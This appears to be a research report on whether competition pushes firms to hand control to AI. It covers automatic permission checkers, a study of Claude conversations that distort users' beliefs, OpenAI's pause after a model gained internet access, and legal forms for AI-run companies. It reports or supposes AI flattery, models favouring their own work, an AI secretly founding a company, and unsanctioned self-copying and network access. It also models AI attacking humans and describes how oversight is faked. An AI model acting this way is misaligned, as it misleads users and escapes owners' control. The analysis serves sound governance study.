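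An automated checker stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both the checker and the person would therefore have raised the checker's 89% by only 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic made automatic checking the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

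Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. In a separate test, the checker missed 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, even after Anthropic had improved it. Still, the gap between the checker and the testers is too large to dismiss, and it complicates the claim that delegation reduces human oversight. Someone who clicks "yes" by habit has very little ability to stop a mistake, so letting a machine decide instead gives up little real control.

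The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. People seem to use much more judgement on an agent's plans than on each command it runs. A company with limited human attention would probably get more control by focusing it on plans, spending limits and access to important systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

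### Is competition the cause?

People are reviewing a smaller share of AI's work in these examples, but the examples don't show that competition is the reason. The study by He and colleagues covered one company, so it couldn't compare companies with many and few rivals. Anthropic's usage figures don't distinguish between customers in competitive and protected markets. Petersson's warning to established companies is a forecast by someone who builds AI-run businesses.

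Limited evidence suggests that human oversight reduces firms' output. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use automatic checking complete about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. If the checking caused the whole difference, a firm that insisted on manual approval would need ten developers to match eight at a rival that used automatic checking. The real effect may be smaller, since productive developers might be more likely to turn the feature on. OpenAI sells a competing coding agent that also has a form of automatic review, so the companies that make these tools may also be competing to interrupt their users less.

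Some executives directly pressure staff to use AI. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reportedly dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Fear of losing to rivals could explain this, but so could enthusiasm for AI or a wish to impress investors.

Researchers could test this better by using the same kind of records from a few hundred companies to check whether human review falls faster where there are more rivals, or soon after a close rival adopts AI. Industries with few competitors, such as electricity supply, often have strict regulators too, so researchers would have to separate the effect of competition from that of regulation. Until someone does this, the argument's first premise, that competition rewards delegation, has more support from theory than from observation.

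### Handing over personal decisions

People also hand decisions to AI outside work, where no rival firm is forcing them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call situational disempowerment. They count a person as disempowered in a situation when their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their moral judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. This is much narrower than the disempowerment Kulveit and co-authors describe.

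To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries and ratings. One model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for their potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one step of a human's.

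About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

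Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude wrote and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the AI.

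Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, including within the most affected subjects. People may have been relying on Claude more, or different people may have been leaving ratings. For example, as models improve, fewer users may complain about simple errors, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

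Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than average. AI companies competing for approval might therefore have a reason to offer systems that agree with people and make decisions for them, as in Davidson's imagined scenario, where customers prefer flattery. But the link to training is weaker than the ratings suggest. When the researchers selected the answers scored highest by one of the models that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people prefer, disempowering answers did not clearly become more or less common.

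The researchers studied conversations with only one company's chatbot and looked at each one separately, so they couldn't follow a person over months. Their results can't show whether someone who asks Claude what to text a partner also becomes less able to direct a company or a government. But the results suggest that some people willingly hand over important decisions, and an owner or board member could do the same.

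### Limits to delegation, and attempts to slow down

AI systems still do some jobs worse than people. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

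This gap in quality may keep people in many jobs for now, but it is weak long-term protection because models are improving quickly. A firm may also accept work that is 82% as good if it is far cheaper. Two Claude models have already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If companies replace human reviewers with AI ones that have this bias, the AI reviewers could approve poor AI work and reject good human work. Mistakes of taste and emphasis are also harder to detect than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so a checker that is excellent at catching those commands might still miss many of these mistakes.

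On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter fits the claim that companies find it hard to hold back alone, since employees who thought their own company could slow down would have less reason to ask the government for help. But the letter is evidence only of what these employees believe, and they don't speak for their companies.

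OpenAI then did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So a company in one of the most competitive industries in the world stopped valuable work and resumed it with more control over it.

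It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have stopped for a year. Its eleven-day pause probably did it little harm compared with a serious accident, and it resumed while its rivals were still racing. The company had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). How much a careful company loses in the long run depends on whether such pauses recur, which Greenblatt's calculation left open. It would lose much less if its rivals had to pause for the same reasons.

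## Legal analysis of firms without human managers

Company law applies equally to competing firms, but it currently does little to make any of them keep people in control. Most large firms must have people in their top positions, but those people can hand nearly all of their work to AI.

### Which positions need a person?

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The same requirement applies across the US, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026). Under a model law that many states follow, shareholders can unanimously abolish the board, but they then control the corporation themselves.

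An AI system therefore can't be a director, though it can do most of a director's work. The seven directors of Marlow Cold Freight, the invented haulier, would still satisfy the Delaware rule after they could no longer check the AI's figures.

A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because it needs no board and its founders can set most of its rules by contract. The law professor Shawn Bayern used this flexibility in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) to design a company with no people in it. A person forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. The program isn't a legal person, but it directs a company that can own property and make contracts.

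The withdrawal is the doubtful step because, under a uniform act that serves as a model for state LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Fagan points out that the act doesn't list this among the rules founders may not change, so they could perhaps override it in the agreement. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Bayern, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), says lawyers typically expect courts to call the result absurd, an objection he doesn't accept. A 2023 article in *Science* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay also argued that the legal framework for such companies already exists, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-managed corporations on the horizon*. But Fagan thinks such companies are probably unlawful once the grace period ends.

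Courts don't seem to have settled whether a company can lawfully have no members. Until they do, a firm with a valuable business would be taking a large risk for a small gain by having none, since it could keep one passive human member at almost no cost. The people most likely to want a company with no members are those who don't want anyone to find them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) makes a similar argument. It argues that programs can already lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies should be banned. It expects them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run ones.

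### States that recognise or forbid AI-run companies

Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, the software-based businesses in the fastest of Critch's scenarios. These organisations usually have human members who vote through the software, so the two states allow a company to be governed by software but have not clearly allowed one with no people.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Those laws don't clearly prevent an AI system from running an LLC, because the company is the legal person and the AI only directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

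Delaware is considering a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. According to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), each AIC would have a single member, who must give it enough capital. Beyond that, the member would not be responsible for the AIC's debts, except in cases of fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs couldn't do banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

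An AIC would have an owner, but the owner could be another company. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which AICs to admit, and it would need to check that a person ultimately owned that company.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will otherwise move abroad, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the programme. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, would help to run it, and Nay's company is helping to design it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. In October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the programme, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

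By November 19 nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature. A supervised trial could produce much better evidence about AI managers than Skyfall's or Andon Labs' own reports. But according to Quinn, the draft would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law. Researchers might have to rely on the state's summary of its own experiment.

### When machines supervise better than directors

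In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to have some system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law. They may rely on subordinates unless they have a reason for suspicion.

Fagan thinks this duty will require less of people as AI improves. In one example, a company prepares tax returns with a program that reads new tax law and updates its own advice. At first the board may need human specialists to check the updates. Once the program is more accurate than the specialists, the directors could probably meet their duty by making sure it stays that way, which might only involve keeping the software up to date. Similarly, accountants aren't expected to check a pocket calculator by hand. Fagan expects the director's job to become more like that of a trustee, who protects property and makes few business decisions.

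The tests of Claude Code's permission requests support part of this argument, because human approval added very little to the automatic checker. But someone still has to establish that the machine is better. That is easy for arithmetic and possible for tax returns, where the authorities eventually find some of the mistakes. A board can't easily do it for a ten-year strategy, and if it asks another AI system to judge, both systems may miss the same problems. Katja Langenbucher, another scholar Fagan cites, thinks boards must keep some ability to overrule the AI.

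Directors also owe this duty to the company, not to the public. In the warehouse example, the review cost the company more than it saved, so dropping the review was good for shareholders but bad for the neighbours. Shareholders would have no reason to sue over that, however strictly courts applied the duty to supervise.

### Who owns an AI system that nobody can trace?

A firm might also lose track of its AI, or pretend to. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent creates without instructions. If so, people could give up ownership of a program, keep using its services and pay no tax on its income. With a 20% tax on profits, an owned service has to make $10 of profit per customer to keep $8. An ownerless one could charge $2 less and keep the same amount, so competition would favour it.

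Fagan would use old rules of property law to give every such system an owner. If someone can trace the system to its origin, the rule is accession, under which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In his example, Parent, Inc. builds an AI to look for gaps between existing patents, and the company tells the AI to make a profit. The AI secretly sets up another company, which uses the AI's unpublished discoveries to sell medical software. Assuming the law allowed such a company, Parent would own it and could be liable for what it did. Parent would have less reason to invest in useful AI if it couldn't keep the results.

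If nobody can trace the system, its ownership would depend on where it runs. An AI on a firm's private servers would go to that firm. An AI hidden in a large commercial cloud would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access to it, much as a wild elk belongs to whoever captures it. When capture costs more than the AI is worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty. Fagan doesn't want the government to own untraceable AI automatically, because without rivals it would have little reason to capture the AI quickly.

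The comparison with wild animals is limited because an AI system, unlike an animal, can exist in many copies. Someone who decrypts one copy may own it while others keep trading. A bounty could also encourage people to release untraceable systems and then claim the reward for finding them. The finder would have to break into other people's cloud accounts, which Fagan acknowledges is currently a crime. These rules would help with taxes and damages, but an owner who has the code doesn't necessarily understand or control what the system does.

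### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, is about how to keep AI traceable. It begins with a hypothetical case in 2030, in which a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and at some point the home network starts using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI visits three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection to the contractor.

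Arbel and colleagues argue that courts need to know which person is behind an AI system's action, so that they can hold careless people responsible. But often no person could have prevented the harm, and courts would then need a way to influence the AI systems directly. A fine works only if it falls on something that has the same goals as the wrongdoer, so punishing one copy of an AI system won't deter another if the two copies don't care about each other.

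The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and a public register would list its human owners. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and anything an AI system did with that key would legally be the A-corp's act. The AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and a bank could check those permissions against the register in a fraction of a second. Browsers already verify the identity of websites in a similar way.

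An AI manager would have good reason to be careful with these permissions. It needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and it would lose both if it gave the key to an agent with different goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the survivors to behave as coherent agents that respond to fines and damages, even if nobody understands how they work internally.

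They don't expect enough firms to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because a pedestrian can't check the credentials of the vehicle that hits them, and some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They think the law would eventually have to require AI agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check that registration, as banks must check who their customers are. In reply to LoPucki's concern that AI-run companies would move to the least regulated countries, they suggest controlling access to American markets and computing power.

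If A-corps did well, they would accumulate wealth, which could speed up disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI will earn a growing share of income anyway, and that without A-corps much of it may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, perhaps reducing output less than taxes on people do, since an AI system may have no use for leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they have a good record, or require companies to train AI in varied ways so that A-corps don't all end up with the same goals.

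This reply is reasonable about inequality but weaker about control. It relies on voters to pass these laws, and Kulveit and co-authors expect voters to lose influence as governments come to depend on AI for revenue. Competition would also favour A-corps with coherent goals, whether or not those goals were good for people. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals. One owner could profit from this, but if many did it, a growing amount of wealth would be spent on goals that no person had chosen.

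### Rights to trade and own property

Salib and Goldstein went further in an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems themselves the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that granting these rights to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's would make humans safer.

They think that people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better by one point whatever the other side does. Now suppose that trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side. Peace is then worth 5, so a side no longer gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Trade on this scale needs enforceable rights, because an AI system has little reason to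 work for payment that people can take back. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do much less.

Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Peace also depends on AI continuing to gain enough from trade. If AI could do nearly everything people do for it, trade might add only half a point for the AI. Peace would then be worth 3.5 to the AI, less than the 4 it could get by attacking, even if people still gained a great deal from trade.

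Salib and Goldstein concede this limit, which Mohseni's model shares. In a discussion of the paper, one of them said that their approach offered no guarantees and would not help people once no mutually beneficial trade was left. Like Smith, they rely on comparative advantage, and they expect trade to last longer than most people assume. But they accept that people could be in serious trouble if the cheapest way for AI to get more electricity were to cover the Earth in solar panels.

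A reader objected that the rights could make things worse by giving a hostile AI time to gather resources until it could win. They suggested granting the rights only to the first advanced systems and limiting how much wealth those systems could own. A-corps avoid some of this danger because the property belongs to a company with human owners who can take it back. But the AI then has less to lose by fighting, and so less reason to keep the peace.

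### Europe's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight more directly. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires companies that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

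The list of high-risk uses includes hiring and managing workers, judging people's creditworthiness, and running critical infrastructure. It doesn't include ordinary business decisions such as setting freight prices, buying lorries or negotiating with suppliers. An AI manager that hired staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, would need human oversight for hiring, but Marlow's AI could make most of its decisions without human oversight.

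These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Many would otherwise have applied from August 2026. EU officials said the necessary technical standards weren't ready, but they also presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive. The delay is therefore some evidence that competition between countries weakens oversight rules, though the EU has kept the rules.

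### Which remedies could survive competition?

A rule protects human control only if someone enforces it and firms can't easily get around it.

| Remedy | Who enforces it | What a firm gains by evading it | Whether the enforcer can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human oversight | Regulators | The cost of careful reviews | Only if they test the reviewers |
| Liability | Injured people and courts | The damages it would have paid | Slowly, and only for harm that someone can prove |
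| Owners' right to stop a system | Owners, with help from courts | Usually little | Yes, if owners know when to act |

Mandatory oversight is the easiest to fake. Suppose a firm's AI makes 50,000 decisions a day and a careful review takes two minutes. The firm would need about 208 people reviewing for eight hours a day. Two people could approve all 50,000 if they spent one second on each, and a regulator who read only the records would see that a person had approved every decision. A rival that reviewed the same number of decisions carefully would have to pay about 206 more salaries.

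Regulators could do better by planting mistakes and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They wouldn't need to understand the AI system or run more tests as the number of decisions grew. Firms might then use an automatic checker for most of the work and have people review the plans and spending limits, which people judge more carefully. That would probably be safer than having a person review every decision, but the law would have to set a standard for results, which Article 14 doesn't do.

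Courts have an advantage over regulators here, because they need to establish only what harm occurred and who is responsible. But a firm can avoid paying for most of the harm by putting a risky AI system in a separate company with few assets. If the system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the separate company has only $1 million, the firm's own expected cost falls to $10,000 a year, unless a court makes the parent company pay. The capital requirement in Delaware's plan and the register of A-corps are useful mainly because they make it harder to avoid liability this way, as compulsory insurance would.

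Liability can't do much about the loss of control itself. When Marlow's directors stop understanding their own company, they haven't injured anyone who could sue, since customers get cheap deliveries and shareholders get higher dividends. Even if every firm paid in full for accidents and pollution, people could still lose the ability to direct the economy.

The right to stop a system comes closer to protecting control, and owners can use it without a regulator. As long as a company has human owners, they can usually remove the AI manager or wind the company up, and a technical shutdown can take seconds. Firms also have little to gain from evading a requirement to have a human owner, unless they want to avoid tax or lawsuits. This is a good reason to forbid companies with no members. The ban would place almost no burden on honest firms, so competition would create little pressure against it.

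But shareholders seldom want to stop a system that is making them money, and stopping it doesn't help if the firm has no other way to do the work. Marlow's shareholders had all the legal rights they needed and still lost their depot. A government could strengthen this right by requiring firms to show that they can replace their AI system. Banks and insurers in the EU must already have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that their most important services depend on. If a regulator required every large haulier to run on a second system for one weekend a year, Marlow would not lose business to rivals that skipped the test, and a failure would be hard to hide.
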